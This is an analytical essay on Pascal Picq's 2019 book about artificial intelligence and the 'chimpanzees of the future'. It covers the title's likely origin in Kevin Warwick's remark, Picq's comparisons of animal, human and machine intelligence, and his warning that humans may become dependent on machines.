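# Pascal Picq's "L'intelligence artificielle et les chimpanzés du futur" (2019): its argument and its reception

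## The author, the book and the origin of its title

*L'intelligence artificielle et les chimpanzés du futur* ("Artificial Intelligence and the Chimpanzees of the Future") is a 2019 book by Pascal Picq, a French paleoanthropologist, a scientist who studies human evolution from fossils and comparison with living apes. Its subtitle, *Pour une anthropologie des intelligences*, calls for an "anthropology of intelligences", which would study human intelligence alongside that of animals and machines instead of placing it above them. Picq thinks that people who have never taken the minds of chimpanzees seriously are badly prepared for artificial ones. He also warns that people who let machines take over their physical and mental abilities may end up as "the chimpanzees of the future". He borrowed the phrase, which a roboticist seems to have coined to describe a quite different group of people.

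### Picq's career

Picq, born in 1954, started out in physics. According to Hominides' *Pascal PICQ*, a profile on a French website about human origins, he took theoretical physics at one Paris university and prehistoric archaeology at another, in parallel, before a doctorate in vertebrate and human paleontology. He then went to Duke University Medical Center in the United States as a postdoctoral researcher and stayed on as a research associate and instructor in anatomy. Back in France he joined the Collège de France, a research institution in Paris whose lectures are open to the public, and worked there with the paleontologist Yves Coppens. His rank was *maître de conférences*, roughly a lecturer or associate professor. (His publisher's English page for one of his books promotes him to the chair of paleoanthropology and prehistory. The same publisher elsewhere calls him a senior lecturer.)

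His own research examined the function of skull shape in hominids, including apes, humans and human ancestors, and the part natural and sexual selection had played in producing it. A skull gives little direct evidence of how its owner hunted, quarrelled or raised young, so for this Picq turned to ethology, the study of animal behaviour, especially in natural conditions. *Sapiens face à sapiens*, the Hominides page on another of his 2019 books, credits him with bringing ethology into evolutionary anthropology.

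A 2001 interview with the radio station RFI, reproduced by Hominides, shows how he reasons from one to the other. He said that thirty years of observing chimpanzees had revealed nearly everything once thought peculiar to humans, including walking on two legs, tools, hunting, food sharing, laughter, empathy and even consciousness. Either chimpanzees and humans acquired these traits separately, or both inherited them from their last common ancestor, which lived in Africa six or seven million years ago. Picq found inheritance more plausible. This inference is standard in evolutionary biology, though his list mixes behaviour that field workers can observe, such as sharing meat, with consciousness, which they can't observe directly. The interview explains much about the later book, because someone who believes chimpanzees have most of the human repertoire will not hear "chimpanzee" as a simple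 insult.

He also campaigned for the protection of great apes and against medical experiments on primates. He argued that captivity makes the results unreliable and that the experiments are immoral because apes suffer and have feelings. "The animal is not a machine", he said of the issue, a remark relevant to his later comparison of animals and machines.

By then he also had an audience in business. His *Un paléoanthropologue dans l'entreprise* ("A Paleoanthropologist in the Company") was published by Eyrolles in 2011. In January 2017 he was due to give the opening talk at a conference on the "uberisation" of society, the spread of platform companies on the model of Uber, in a room at the National Assembly, but problems with the building's security checks prevented it. *Le Monde* covered his 2017 book in its management pages. He explains the title of the 2019 book in an interview, *Are machines,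 like animals, governed by the laws of evolution?* (2019), from the annual report of Dassault Systèmes, a French maker of design software. The company's note on him lists among his interests innovation, robotics and transhumanism, the movement that wants to extend human abilities and lifespan through technology.

This second career influenced his vocabulary. In his writing on technology, Picq uses "adaptation" to mean both a Darwinian process and something he advises firms and citizens to do, and he moves easily between the two meanings. In the 2017 book he likens the economist's inventor and entrepreneur to the biologist's variation and selection, and he credits Joseph Schumpeter with speaking of an evolutionary economics as early as 1912. The comparison will appeal to managers, but it leaves out the fact that organisms do not decide to adapt.

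### From ape politics to robots

That 2017 book, *Qui va prendre le pouvoir ? Les grands singes, les hommes politiques ou les robots* ("Who will take power? Great apes, politicians or robots"), is the direct forerunner of the 2019 one. Odile Jacob published both, the first on 10 May 2017, three days after the run-off of the French presidential election. The most detailed outline of the 2017 book is in *M. Picq fait de la prospective*, a review that Pièces et main d'œuvre, a group of anti-technology writers in Grenoble, posted that September. The review is openly hostile, but it quotes the book at length and gives page numbers.

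The book has three parts. "Les singes et les affaires humaines" (apes and human affairs) consists of twelve portraits, including those of the baboon, the orangutan and the macaque. "Machiavel chez les chimpanzés" (Machiavelli among the chimpanzees) focuses on chimpanzee politics, with comparisons to French presidents from Giscard to Hollande. Only the last part, "De la planète des singes à la planète des robots" (from the planet of the apes to the planet of the robots), discusses machines, and the reviewers thought it was unrelated to the other two.

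Picq explains the link near the end of the essay. He asks how people will cope with increasingly autonomous artificial intelligences if they cannot understand the intelligence of chimpanzees and bonobos, their closest living relatives. In French, *intelligence artificielle* and *intelligence animale* share the abbreviation IA, and Picq wrote that the two have closer ties than their acronym where the future of the species is concerned. He calls this the anthropological basis of the whole essay. It is essentially the thesis of the 2019 book, though the some three hundred pages before it are largely about something else.

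Picq also answers the question in the 2017 book's title. A warm review in Revue Politique et Parlementaire quotes him as saying that humans will passively hand power to robots, rather than robots seizing it. He was already calling this danger the "planet of the robots" syndrome, a modern version of the Planet of the Apes syndrome, his name for the decline of humans who let others do everything for them. He was fairly cheerful about the machines themselves, however. He pointed out that Germany had both more robots and more industrial jobs than France, and he called a world in which robots work and humans enjoy their leisure a reasonable utopia.

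Odile Jacob's English description presents the book very differently, as a tour of seven great periods of progress from *Homo erectus* to "improved man". The three-part outline is more trustworthy because page quotations are better evidence than a blurb. The blurb comes with a passage by the author that fits his later work. Picq (2017), in *Who will take power?*, recalls that stone tools and fire changed the bodies and mental capacities of early humans some two million years ago. He thinks nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science are now doing the same, and that only the scope and speed of the change are new.

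A year later, Picq (2018) published a 331-page book on transhumanism, *Le Nouvel âge de l'humanité*, with Allary. It presents the digital era as a new age of humanity after the Paleolithic, the Neolithic, the ages of metal and the industrial revolutions. According to its subtitle, the book explains the challenges of transhumanism to a schoolgirl.

*L'intelligence artificielle et les chimpanzés du futur* followed in early 2019. The publisher's English catalogue, Odile Jacob's *Pascal Picq*, describes it in a single line as "a lucid and enlightening look by a paleoanthropologist" at the challenges of AI. The politicians in the 2017 title are gone, AI has moved from last place to first, and the apes, previously contenders for power, now represent what humans might become. In a later lecture for a university audience in Nantes, *L'IA et le nouvel âge des intelligences*, Picq was still calling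 for an anthropology of intelligences, the phrase in the book's subtitle.

Picq was writing for a public that had heard a great deal about AI in a short time. Fournier (2018), in *Intelligence, Still Artificial*, began a review of the philosopher Catherine Malabou's 2017 book on human and synthetic brains by remarking on the growing public attention to the subject. The physician and entrepreneur Laurent Alexandre had published *La Guerre des intelligences* ("The War of Intelligences") in the same year, and *La Guerre des Intelligences* (2018), a review in the journal *Hegel*, called it well timed, given the many articles and interviews on where humanity was heading. In March 2018 Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, delivered a report for the government meant to guide French AI strategy, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle* ("Giving a meaning to artificial intelligence").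 Talking to Dassault Systèmes, Picq singled out one of its main recommendations, to open the "black box" and find out what happens inside the machine, because he thinks people's acceptance of AI depends on it. The comparison between humans and apes was also in dispute. In May 2019 Odile Jacob published a book by the biologist Alain Prochiantz, also of the Collège de France, with nearly the opposite emphasis to Picq's. Prochiantz (2019), in *A Monkey, Yourself*, insists that humans are not animals like any others, and refuses to put the twigs chimpanzees use to fish for termites on a level with the Sistine Chapel.

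### Warwick's chimpanzees and Picq's

The title phrase most likely comes from Kevin Warwick, a British engineer who was professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading and became famous for experimenting on his own body. In 2002 Warwick had the nerves of his forearm connected to a computer. According to Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters*, when he closed his fist in New York, a robotic hand in his laboratory in Reading, 3,400 miles away, did the same. Daniela Cerqui, who began ethnographic fieldwork on Warwick in 2004, reports that he hoped to become the first member of a new species, the cyborg, which he defined as a fusion of the human nervous system with machines. Some colleagues admired him for it, and others attacked him fiercely.

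The remark circulates in French, and Pièces et main d'œuvre quotes it in the 2017 review. Warwick says that those who decide to remain human and refuse implants will have a serious handicap, and that they will form a sub-species and be "les chimpanzés du futur". The group cites *Libération* of 12 May 2002. Seven months after the review, it reprinted the sentence in its *Entretien avec Le Comptoir* (2018) with the same date but one verb changed, from *s'implanter* ("have implants") to *s'augmenter* ("enhance themselves"). The newspaper can have printed at most one of these versions. The date is also a little odd, since 12 May 2002 was a Sunday and *Libération* has no Sunday print edition. The reference may be a day out, or it may be to the newspaper's website.

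The season, at least, is right, since Warwick had his second implant operation on 14 March 2002 and the press covered him heavily that spring. DW's *The Weird Metamorphosis of Kevin Warwick, World's First Cyborg* (2002), published two weeks after the operation, quotes him calling his birth as a human "an accident of fate".

Warwick certainly held this view. He told Scientific American, in English, that people without implants would be "some sort of subspecies", although he compared them to cows, not chimpanzees. Years later, in *Transhumanism*, Warwick (2016) asked whether transhumans will come to regard humans as humans now regard "cows or chimpanzees". The exact French sentence has weaker support, so it is best treated as a fair report of his view whose wording remains uncertain.

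Picq's critics used the phrase as a title before he did. In September 2017 Pièces et main d'œuvre published its *Manifeste des Chimpanzés du futur contre le transhumanisme*, a 348-page book in which the people Warwick had dismissed take his insult as their name. Reviewing an earlier book by Picq that same month, the group complained that he had never mentioned Warwick's threat. About eighteen months later, Picq used the phrase in his own title. He may have found it in the writings of this group, which despised his work, but he may equally have met it elsewhere.

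Asked by Dassault Systèmes about the title's origin, Picq credits "one of the pioneers of robotics", whom he does not name, with saying that those who refuse to accept AI will be the chimpanzees of the future. He adds, "I don't think he really understands how intelligent chimpanzees are." The remark is close enough to Warwick's that he is very probably the pioneer, in which case Picq has altered his words.

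Warwick's sentence is about people who refuse a surgical operation. He separates cyborgs from everyone who has "decided to remain human", and he expects the two groups to diverge until one is a sub-species of the other. In Picq's retelling, people refuse a technology that stays outside the body, and he leaves out the sub-species. An office worker who relies on translation software all day but has no electrodes in her arm is a chimpanzee of the future by Warwick's standard, as is nearly everyone now alive. She is not one by the standard Picq attributes to the roboticist, because she has accepted AI.

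The alteration is understandable, because Warwick had tied implants to AI from the start. Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines* sets out his reasoning. Intelligence allowed humans to dominate other species, but computers are improving faster than brains, so machines will overtake and enslave humans, whose only hope is to become cyborgs and share in the machines' capabilities. Since Warwick saw implants as a way to keep up with AI, someone recalling his remark years later could easily remember the AI and forget the implants. But his case for implants is what makes him a transhumanist. In the same interview Picq says he does not believe the transhumanist forecast that people will augment themselves with technology because natural human development has peaked. A warning about AI therefore gave his book a more fitting title than a warning about implants would have.

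Picq then uses the phrase to give a different warning. In both versions of the remark, the roboticist threatens people who hold back from technology, whereas Picq worries about people who let it take over. He says that if machines replace our physical and cognitive abilities, "we will end up being enslaved by them". The office worker with her translation software was not at risk in the retold remark, but for Picq she is if she can no longer read the foreign language herself. He does not object to her using the software. He wants people to "co-evolve intelligently" with both machines and animal intelligence, and he sees the roboticist's low opinion of chimpanzees as an example of the ignorance that hinders this.

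## How Picq compares animal, human and machine intelligence

Picq compares animal, human and machine intelligence in the last part of the 2017 book, in the interview about the 2019 book and in the Nantes lecture. Across the three, he argues that evolution has produced many kinds of intelligence and that the human kind is one of them, not the highest. In his view, people who refuse to accept this have misjudged apes, whose minds are most like their own, and will misjudge machines for the same reason. He proposes the anthropology of intelligences as a remedy.

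### Many intelligences and one prejudice

In the Nantes lecture, Picq attacks the belief that *Homo sapiens* dominates the history of life through its intelligence. He wants people to recognise the many intelligences on this planet rather than look for "illusory" extraterrestrial ones. He describes the human brain as above all a social brain, made for exchange with other intelligences. His anthropology therefore has to cover the minds of apes, the differences among human minds, and how humans interact with non-human ones.

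The case against ranking intelligence on a single ladder is a good one, because a ranking needs a common scale and the usual scale favours the humans who devised it. The French biologist Emmanuelle Pouydebat makes this point in a book on animal intelligence. According to Odile Jacob's *Emmanuelle Pouydebat*, the classical definition includes language among the mental functions that make up intelligence, so it is no surprise that humans come out on top. Pouydebat looks instead at how animals, from ants and spiders to chimpanzees, adapt to their circumstances. An ant colony can find a short path to food although no ant knows the route, because ants lay scent as they walk and the scent builds up faster on the shorter path. It is hard to say whether that is more or less intelligent than a chimpanzee cracking a nut, since the ants' ability belongs to the whole colony rather than to one animal.

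Even if species cannot be ranked on a single ladder of intelligence, humans may still be far ahead of every other species in language or in building on what earlier generations learned.

In a passage from the 2017 book that Pièces et main d'œuvre quote, Picq writes that our cultures still refuse to admit that great apes have social and political intelligence and, "pour les mêmes raisons imbéciles" (for the same idiotic reasons), are not preparing to live with the new machine intelligences. On this view, both mistakes come from the same prejudice, that only humans really think.

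That is plausible for people who dismiss machines, but not for people who credit them with too much. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a program that mostly turned a user's sentences into questions, and was disturbed to find people confiding in it. Someone can underrate chimpanzees, which do not talk, and still overrate a chatbot because it does. Picq's remedy might correct the first error but not the second. It might even encourage the second, since a person who has learned to see minds in unfamiliar places may start to see them where there are none.

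### From behaviourism to "cognitive" machines

Picq's most developed parallel between animals and machines comes from the history of psychology. Behaviourists studied what goes into a mind and what comes out, and treated its inner workings as a "black box". They would record what a rat saw, what it did and what reward followed, without asking what it believed. Experiments gradually made this approach hard to sustain. The American psychologist Edward Tolman let rats wander through a maze for days with no reward. Once food appeared, they soon ran the maze about as well as rats that had been fed there all along. They had evidently learned the layout earlier, which a record of rewards could not explain. Cognitive science took internal representations, such as the rats' knowledge of the maze, as its subject.

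Picq tells Dassault Systèmes that a current of ideas similar to behaviourism is emerging around AI. People worry about what is in the machine's black box, as researchers once declined to ask what was in the animal's. He asks, without answering, whether machines are moving beyond task-oriented "behaviourist" systems, which he calls weak AI, to sentient "cognitive" ones, "the strong AI of the future". He had been surer two years earlier in the 2017 book, where, as quoted by Pièces et main d'œuvre, he said cognitive machines were due "in the near future" and equated them with strong AI.

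The parallel is flawed because Picq asks about a change in the machines themselves. When psychologists abandoned behaviourism, they changed how they studied rats, which had been learning the layout of mazes all along. A closer equivalent would be AI researchers moving from measuring what a system does to finding out how it does it. On that reading the parallel is a good one, and it fits Picq's support for opening the black box. The philosopher Daniel Andler and the cognitive scientist Mehdi Khamassi take a similar position in *IA, quo vadis ?* (2026), arguing that nobody can tell what present systems are really capable of without some idea of how they operate.

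Some scientists still defend studying behaviour from the outside. Bonnefon (2019), in *Is a Robot just another "Animal"?*, summarises an appeal that he and 22 other scientists had just published in *Nature* for a new science of machine behaviour, modelled on the science of animal behaviour. He gives three reasons why reading the program is not enough. The code may be a trade secret. A machine that learns may change in ways its code does not reveal. Even a machine whose behaviour is predictable from its code will affect people, who are not programmable, and their reactions will change how it behaves. Bonnefon argues that computer science will not replace the observation of machines, just as genetics and brain anatomy did not replace the observation of animals. His argument is probably the best support Picq's programme has, because it borrows the methods of animal research without assuming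 that machines have minds like those of animals.

Picq's division of machines into weak and strong has held up less well. It combines the range of tasks a machine can do with whether it feels anything, though the two need not go together. The leading systems of 2026 fit neither category, because they can write software, prove theorems and hold conversations rather than only perform set tasks, but nobody has shown that they are sentient. Picq was right, though, to take seriously the idea that machines might come up with hypotheses and that people would then call them creative.

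Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who leads the French research team Flowers, objects to the distinction for another reason. He says in an interview that he doubts intelligences have a natural ordering of the kind "strong versus weak" suggests. Picq says the same about animals, yet he applies this two-level ranking to machines.

### Growing children and flocking birds

Picq supports his view that AI belongs in the same study as animals with two comparisons from biology, both made to Dassault Systèmes. One is with ontogenesis, the development of an individual. Robotics, he says, draws on how children learn to talk and walk between the ages of two and four. (Most children take their first steps earlier, at around one.) In the field of developmental robotics, researchers build a machine with few skills and let it acquire more by trying things out, instead of programming each movement. Some use the machines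 to learn about children. A Dr Nagai, interviewed by JDZB, the Japanese-German Center in Berlin, studies the development of human cognition with computational models, partly to design support for people with developmental impairments. Nagai also says that human intelligence, unlike AI, is open-ended and acquires many abilities together and continuously, a contrast that Picq leaves out.

Picq's other comparison is with phylogenesis, the evolution and diversity of species. He points to the variety of natural designs that engineers can copy, and gives the example of the self-driving car, whose algorithms he says are inspired by swarms, shoals and flocks. The idea is sound. In 1987 the programmer Craig Reynolds simulated convincing flocks by giving each bird three rules: keep clear of your neighbours, match their direction and speed, and stay near the middle of the group. These rules let the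 flock turn together without a leader. In 2009 Nissan used a similar approach in small robot cars that avoided one another like fish in a shoal. The example is weaker for cars in ordinary traffic, because their hardest task is to recognise and predict what is around them, and engineers do this mainly with neural networks trained on driving data.

Phylogenesis is a history of descent, in which each species inherits most of its design from its ancestors, so a car does not join the tree of life by copying a flock. An engineer can take one rule from starlings and another from ants, then discard both the following year. Picq's examples show that biology is a good source of ideas for AI, but they give little reason to expect the result to resemble an animal mind.

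### How clever are chimpanzees?

Picq could draw on decades of fieldwork when he said that the roboticist who inspired his title did not understand how intelligent chimpanzees are. *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, has since added an experiment that supports his view. It tested whether chimpanzees change their minds for good reasons.

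The team worked with orphaned chimpanzees rescued from the wild at the Ngamba Island Chimpanzee Sanctuary in Uganda. Between 15 and 23 animals volunteered for each of the five experiments, according to ThePrint's *AI thinks it's smart. Chimps may beg to differ*, a Bloomberg column. In the basic version, a researcher hid a piece of apple in one of two boxes. The chimpanzee received a clue, chose a box, received a clue pointing to the other box, and could then switch. According to ScienceAlert, seeing the apple go in or seeing it through a clear side of the box counted as strong evidence, while a rattle or a few crumbs counted as weak evidence.

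A rational animal should weigh each clue by its strength, regardless of the order in which the clues arrive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rattle makes the left box twice as likely as the right one to hold the food, and that a glimpse of apple makes the right box twenty times as likely as the left. Starting from even odds, the two clues together favour the right box by ten to one, whichever comes first. An animal that simply follows the latest clue would choose the left box if the rattle came last and the right box if the glimpse did.

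The chimpanzees behaved as a formal model of rational belief revision predicted. Schleihauf and colleagues report that the animals kept their first belief when the evidence against it was weaker and gave it up when that evidence was stronger. Popular Science's *Chimpanzees shock biologists with rational thinking* adds that the team checked that the animals were not just favouring the most recent evidence. It also reports that researchers usually associate such reasoning with children of about four.

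An animal can weigh clues without thinking about its own reasons. Philosophers separate first-order evidence, which bears on how things are, from higher-order evidence, which bears on whether the first-order evidence is any good. In an example from *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*, a person who expects tomatoes in the pantry and finds none drops the belief at once, without thinking about the quality of the evidence. Learning that a source is unreliable is different, because it is not direct evidence about the tomatoes. The chimpanzees were given higher-order evidence too. ThePrint reports that when the researchers revealed that what had looked like fruit was only a picture, the chimpanzees discounted it, recalled weaker clues from earlier and used those to find the food. This is the best evidence in the study for metacognition, the ability to assess one's own knowledge. By contrast,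 *Nonverbal Rationality?*, a study of two-year-old children, dogs and pigs, found that all three responded unselectively to unreliability, though to different degrees.

An earlier study, *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024), provides similar evidence. Chimpanzees picked one of two cups and could then exchange their choice for a smaller but certain reward. They did so more often when they had not seen where the food went. Call also worked on the 2025 study, so the two are not wholly independent. The samples are small, and sanctuary chimpanzees have spent much of their lives around people. Still, Picq's opinion of chimpanzees looks better supported now than when he gave it.

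This weakens the title's comparison less than he suggests. A "chimpanzee of the future" belongs to the species that lost, and an intelligent species can still lose. Pièces et main d'œuvre point out that the 2017 book opens with the prediction that the great apes will have disappeared by 2050. Picq later adds that the last survivors will live in the few forests humans have spared or, more probably, in zoos. If chimpanzees can weigh evidence and humans are wiping them out anyway, the ability to reason does not protect a species from a more powerful one, which makes the roboticist's comparison more alarming.

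### Japan's monkeys and Japan's robots

Picq told Dassault Systèmes that a striking difference between French and Japanese ways of thinking explains why Japan is ahead in ethology and why people there accept humanoid robots more easily. He did not describe the difference, beyond saying that AI disturbs beliefs about the nature of things that people have held for thousands of years. The usual explanation is that Shinto and Buddhism draw no sharp line between people, animals and objects, whereas Christianity gives souls only to humans and Descartes called animals machines.

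The half about animals has a historical basis. In 1948 Kinji Imanishi of Kyoto University and his students began to observe wild Japanese macaques. They identified every monkey, named many of them and followed families and ranks over the years, at a time when many Western scientists considered naming animals sentimental. In 1953, on the islet of Koshima, a young female named Imo started washing the sand off sweet potatoes. Her playmates and mother took up the habit, followed by much of the troop, which gave Imanishi's group a strong candidate for animal culture. Jane Goodall did not begin naming chimpanzees in Tanzania until 1960.

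But Japan also has wild monkeys over much of its territory and France has none, which explains much of why the Japanese studied monkeys first. Picq's claim was also about ethology as a whole, whereas Japan was early in primatology, a narrower field. The founders of ethology who shared the 1973 Nobel Prize were two Austrians, Karl von Frisch and Konrad Lorenz, and a Dutchman, Nikolaas Tinbergen.

Surveys give less support to the half about robots. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues (2007) gave a questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots to 467 people in seven countries, about half of them recruited through online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The Americans were the most positive and the Mexicans the most negative, while the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. Karl MacDorman and colleagues, in *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (2009), compared staff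 at a Japanese and an American university, using a test of automatic associations as well as direct questions. The Japanese had far more experience of robots, yet both groups had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots and linked weapons more strongly with robots than with humans. MacDorman and colleagues concluded that other factors explain Japan's heavy use of robots better than attitudes do, and suggested factors such as economic structure, government policy, history and religion.

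Neither sample represents a whole nation, and MacDorman compared the Japanese with Americans, not the French. The two cultures may still have different ideas about robots. *Le théâtre et les robots*, an interview about robots on stage, starts from the premise that Europeans and Japanese conceive of the natural, the artificial and the human differently. But people with a different idea of what a robot is are not necessarily more willing to live with one. A speaker in the JDZB interviews warns that it is enormously difficult to discuss which images of AI serve which purposes without constructing cultural differences oneself. Picq seems to do this when he attributes a true story about monkeys and a popular belief about robots to the same cause, without evidence that they share it.

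### Where the animal analogy fails

Picq argues that we can learn about humans from chimpanzees because traits that both species inherited from a common ancestor are evidence about the origins of the human mind. Humans and language models have no common ancestor. When a model produces a sentence that sounds sympathetic, it resembles human sympathy because developers trained the model on text that people wrote.

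Chatbots reverse Picq's comparison because they have language but none of humans' evolutionary history, whereas chimpanzees share most of that history and have no language. In 1637, Descartes argued that neither an animal nor a machine could arrange words to answer the sense of whatever was said to it, and he took this as a sign that both lacked reason. Chimpanzees still fail his test, but the chatbots of 2026 pass it easily. Long experience of reading intelligence in gestures, alliances and tool use is poor preparation for judging a system that gives fluent explanations of itself but may be wrong about how it works.

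Having a body also matters. The apple experiment works because a chimpanzee wants the apple, a desire rooted in hunger and survival. A language model does not get hungry, and its goals come from training and people's instructions. The contrast is weaker for the machines Picq often has in mind, since robots have bodies and sensors, but they have no evolved drive to eat either. Machines can also pass on what they have learned in a way no animal can, whereas one chimpanzee has to watch another to pick up a technique. Bonnefon asks whether an open archive of algorithms for autonomous cars could let one model's programming spread to all the others before a regulator noticed a fault.

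Some contrasts that favour animals are out of date. ThePrint contrasts the careful chimpanzees with chatbots that give confident wrong answers because their training rewards guessing boldly over admitting ignorance. It adds that chatbots lack the probabilistic logic needed for sound judgement. The complaint about overconfidence is fair, but the broader claim about judgement is hard to reconcile with systems that prove new theorems and find their own mistakes while working on a program for hours.

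The habits of good animal research are more useful for studying machines than its findings are. In the early 1900s a Berlin horse named Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to tiny movements by his questioners and failed when they did not know the answer. The controls in the chimpanzee study likewise test simple explanations first. A language model needs different controls because, given the two-box puzzle in writing, it might reason its way to the apple or might reproduce the answer from the *Science* paper in its training data.

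## Picq's warning about dependence on machines

Picq's warning could be right even if his comparison of machines with animals is wrong, because the warning is mainly about what people do. According to Revue Politique et Parlementaire, Picq dismisses the killer robots of the *Terminator* films in his 2017 book and sees the danger in physical and intellectual laziness. He repeats the warning in the interview about the 2019 book and calls the condition the Planet of the Apes syndrome, after Pierre Boulle's 1963 novel *La Planète des singes*.

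### The argument step by step

Put in order, what Picq says in the two places amounts to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines are taking over more and more of people's physical and mental work.
2. People who stop using an ability lose it.
3. People who have lost an ability depend on whatever now does the work for them.
4. People who depend on something for nearly everything are in its power.

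If people let machines do everything, then, they will end up enslaved by machines that never had to seize power.

The 2017 book supports the first premise with everyday examples, which Pièces et main d'œuvre quote: online banking, automatic tills, autopilots, automated financial trading, telephone menus that drive callers mad and GPS devices that lead drivers astray. Most of these spare people trouble more than they replace skill. Queuing at a bank takes no mental effort, although finding the way across an unfamiliar city may have been useful exercise for the mind. The premise is much stronger in 2026, because machines now write, translate and program, which people learn to do well only through long practice.

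Laziness explains only some of the dependence Picq fears. Competition can also produce it. A translator whose clients will pay only for correcting machine output may want to translate from scratch, but would lose the work to someone cheaper. Advice to stay active will not help people in that position much.

The second premise is true of individuals, who lose muscle strength and forget languages without practice, but Picq also made a claim about the species when he told Dassault Systèmes that "humankind's days will be numbered". Children do not inherit their parents' lack of practice. A species can lose an ability it no longer needs, as blind cave fish lost their sight, but this takes many generations, as mutations accumulate without selection to remove the harmful ones. A culture can lose a skill much faster by not teaching it, and can recover it as long as books and a few teachers survive.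 If the syndrome is real, it must work through culture, and its early stages should be reversible.

The warning also seems to clash with Picq's "reasonable utopia", in which robots work while humans enjoy their leisure. But his word for leisure is *otium*, the Roman term for free time that a person might spend on study, writing or friendship, and so keep using their mind. In the passages that Pièces et main d'œuvre quote, his worry about this utopia is social. He asks whether it can exist without an ever wider split between elites and everyone else, and cites the film *Elysium*, in which the rich live in orbit above a ruined Earth. He leaves open why most people would choose study over the laziness he predicts elsewhere.

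### Boulle's apes and La Boétie's tyrant

Boulle's novel follows a journalist, Ulysse Mérou, to a planet where apes wear clothes, run laboratories and hunt mute, naked humans. In Picq's reading, as *Le Monde* summarised it in July 2017, machines had produced everything people needed and domesticated apes had provided every service. The humans became physically and mentally inactive and ended up enslaved.

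The novel supports much of this. Late in the book, ape scientists stimulate a woman's brain and she recites memories of her distant ancestors. The voices describe a "cerebral laziness" that made even detective stories too tiring to read. But they also describe apes who learned to speak, used speech to object to orders, drove people from their homes and finally came after them with whips. Boulle's humans decline but are also overthrown, which Picq half acknowledges in the 2017 book when he contrasts robots with the apes "in the novel", who do take power.

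Literary critics can also read Boulle's novel without treating decline as its main subject. Viguier (2021), in *La Planète des singes de Pierre Boulle (1963)*, reads it as a story about what would have happened if apes had evolved into *Sapiens* and humans had never reached that stage. On this reading, the apes mirror modern people.

Clifford Simak's *City* (1952) fits the syndrome better than Boulle's story does. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Clifford Simak et Pierre Boulle* compares the two. In *City*, dogs succeed humanity after watching over it through millennia of decline with the help of robots. The robots do not rebel, and their excessive helpfulness contributes to the decline, as Picq expects of real robots.

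Picq draws on Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century French magistrate, for the idea that people give power away. In his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, La Boétie asked how one man can rule millions who could easily overpower him. He answered that a tyrant has only the eyes, hands and soldiers that his subjects lend him, so he will fall without a fight if they stop serving him. In the 2017 book, Picq writes that people who stop being active because artificial intelligence makes life easy will put themselves in the same kind of servitude.

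The comparison with La Boétie works better for how servitude begins than for how it ends. La Boétie blamed habit above all, and he also described how rulers kept people docile with games and theatres. His subjects could stop obeying at once and go on ploughing their own fields, but a hospital that has let its staff forget how to work without software can't immediately switch it off. La Boétie's tyrant was also a person, supported by a few favourites who profited from him, each with hundreds of dependants who profited in turn. Picq's version has no obvious master, since a navigation app is only a tool, though the company that owns it may gain a great deal when users get lost without it.

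Picq comes closer to addressing such companies in the Nantes lecture. Its exact year is unknown, but it is probably later than the book. The university's undated page for the recording describes him as a former researcher at the Collège de France, while Dassault Systèmes still listed him as an associate professor there in June 2019. According to the summary, Picq asks what happens to the social brain and to people's relations with one another when they submit to networks and "algorithms of attention". These algorithms choose which video or post comes next, usually to keep the user watching.

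This is a different way of becoming dependent. A translation program weakens a skill by making it unnecessary, even if its makers would prefer otherwise. A video feed takes up time that its user might have spent on something else, without doing a task for them, and its makers earn more when it does. La Boétie's theatres resemble the feed much more than the translation program.

### Co-adaptation and co-evolution

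Picq's remedy is for people to "co-evolve intelligently" with machines and with animal intelligence. He distinguishes co-evolution from co-adaptation, which he illustrates with the orchid and the butterfly. As the flower's tube grows longer, so does the insect's proboscis, until neither species could survive without the other. In co-evolution, as he uses the word, one species provides a service to a second, which provides one to a third, and a change in any of them alters the selection acting on the others.

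Biologists usually call the orchid case co-evolution as well. Paul Ehrlich and Peter Raven popularized the term in 1964 with a paper on butterflies and the plants their caterpillars eat. In 1980 Daniel Janzen defined it strictly as a trait in one population evolving in response to a trait in another, which then evolves in response to that change. This definition fits pairs of species well, while biologists call Picq's wider web "diffuse" co-evolution. His claim about extinction is also too simple. In the best-known case, a Madagascan orchid has nectar at the bottom of a spur about thirty centimetres long. Darwin predicted in 1862 that a moth with a tongue that long must exist, and entomologists later found it. The orchid would be in serious trouble without the moth, but the moth can drink from other flowers.

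The labels are unusual, but the distinction is useful for thinking about machines. The slavery Picq fears looks like what he calls co-adaptation, in which a partner becomes so specialised that it cannot live alone. A person with many tools, colleagues and skills of their own is more like a species in a web of partners, which can lose one and carry on. A firm could apply this by keeping a second supplier and having its staff do some work by hand.

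Picq counts three co-evolutions in human history. The first involves all organisms and has never stopped. Humans still co-evolve with the microbes in their bodies, which he notes AI tools now help researchers study. The second is between people and their own techniques and cultures. He calls humans a "very malleable species" that can change quickly in body and mind. For example, after some peoples took up dairying, a genetic variant that lets adults digest milk spread among them within the last ten thousand years. Picq considers this second co-evolution exclusively human, which is slightly surprising given his strong emphasis on chimpanzee tools. He could answer that nobody has shown that nut-cracking altered chimpanzees' bodies.

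In 2019 he thought a third co-evolution was about to begin, in which technology would transform people's relations with ecosystems and their knowledge of other species. His example is One Health, an approach that combines human and veterinary medicine to deal with emerging diseases, some of which might cause pandemics. The interview appeared about six months before the first known cases of Covid-19, which made the example more relevant. But people planned One Health, whereas evolution has no foresight, and lineages that co-evolve do not always benefit. Parasites, for example, harm their hosts. His remedy therefore depends mostly on acting "intelligently", which is a matter of politics, education and design, and biology gives little guidance on these.

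Picq also says that part of AI is moving towards "artificial Darwinism". In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin wrote that natural selection requires individuals to vary, offspring to resemble their parents, and some variants to leave more offspring than others. Some AI meets all three conditions. In a genetic algorithm, a programmer creates a population of candidate solutions, scores them, copies the best with random changes and repeats the process. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve did something similar with computer code, using a language model to propose the changes.

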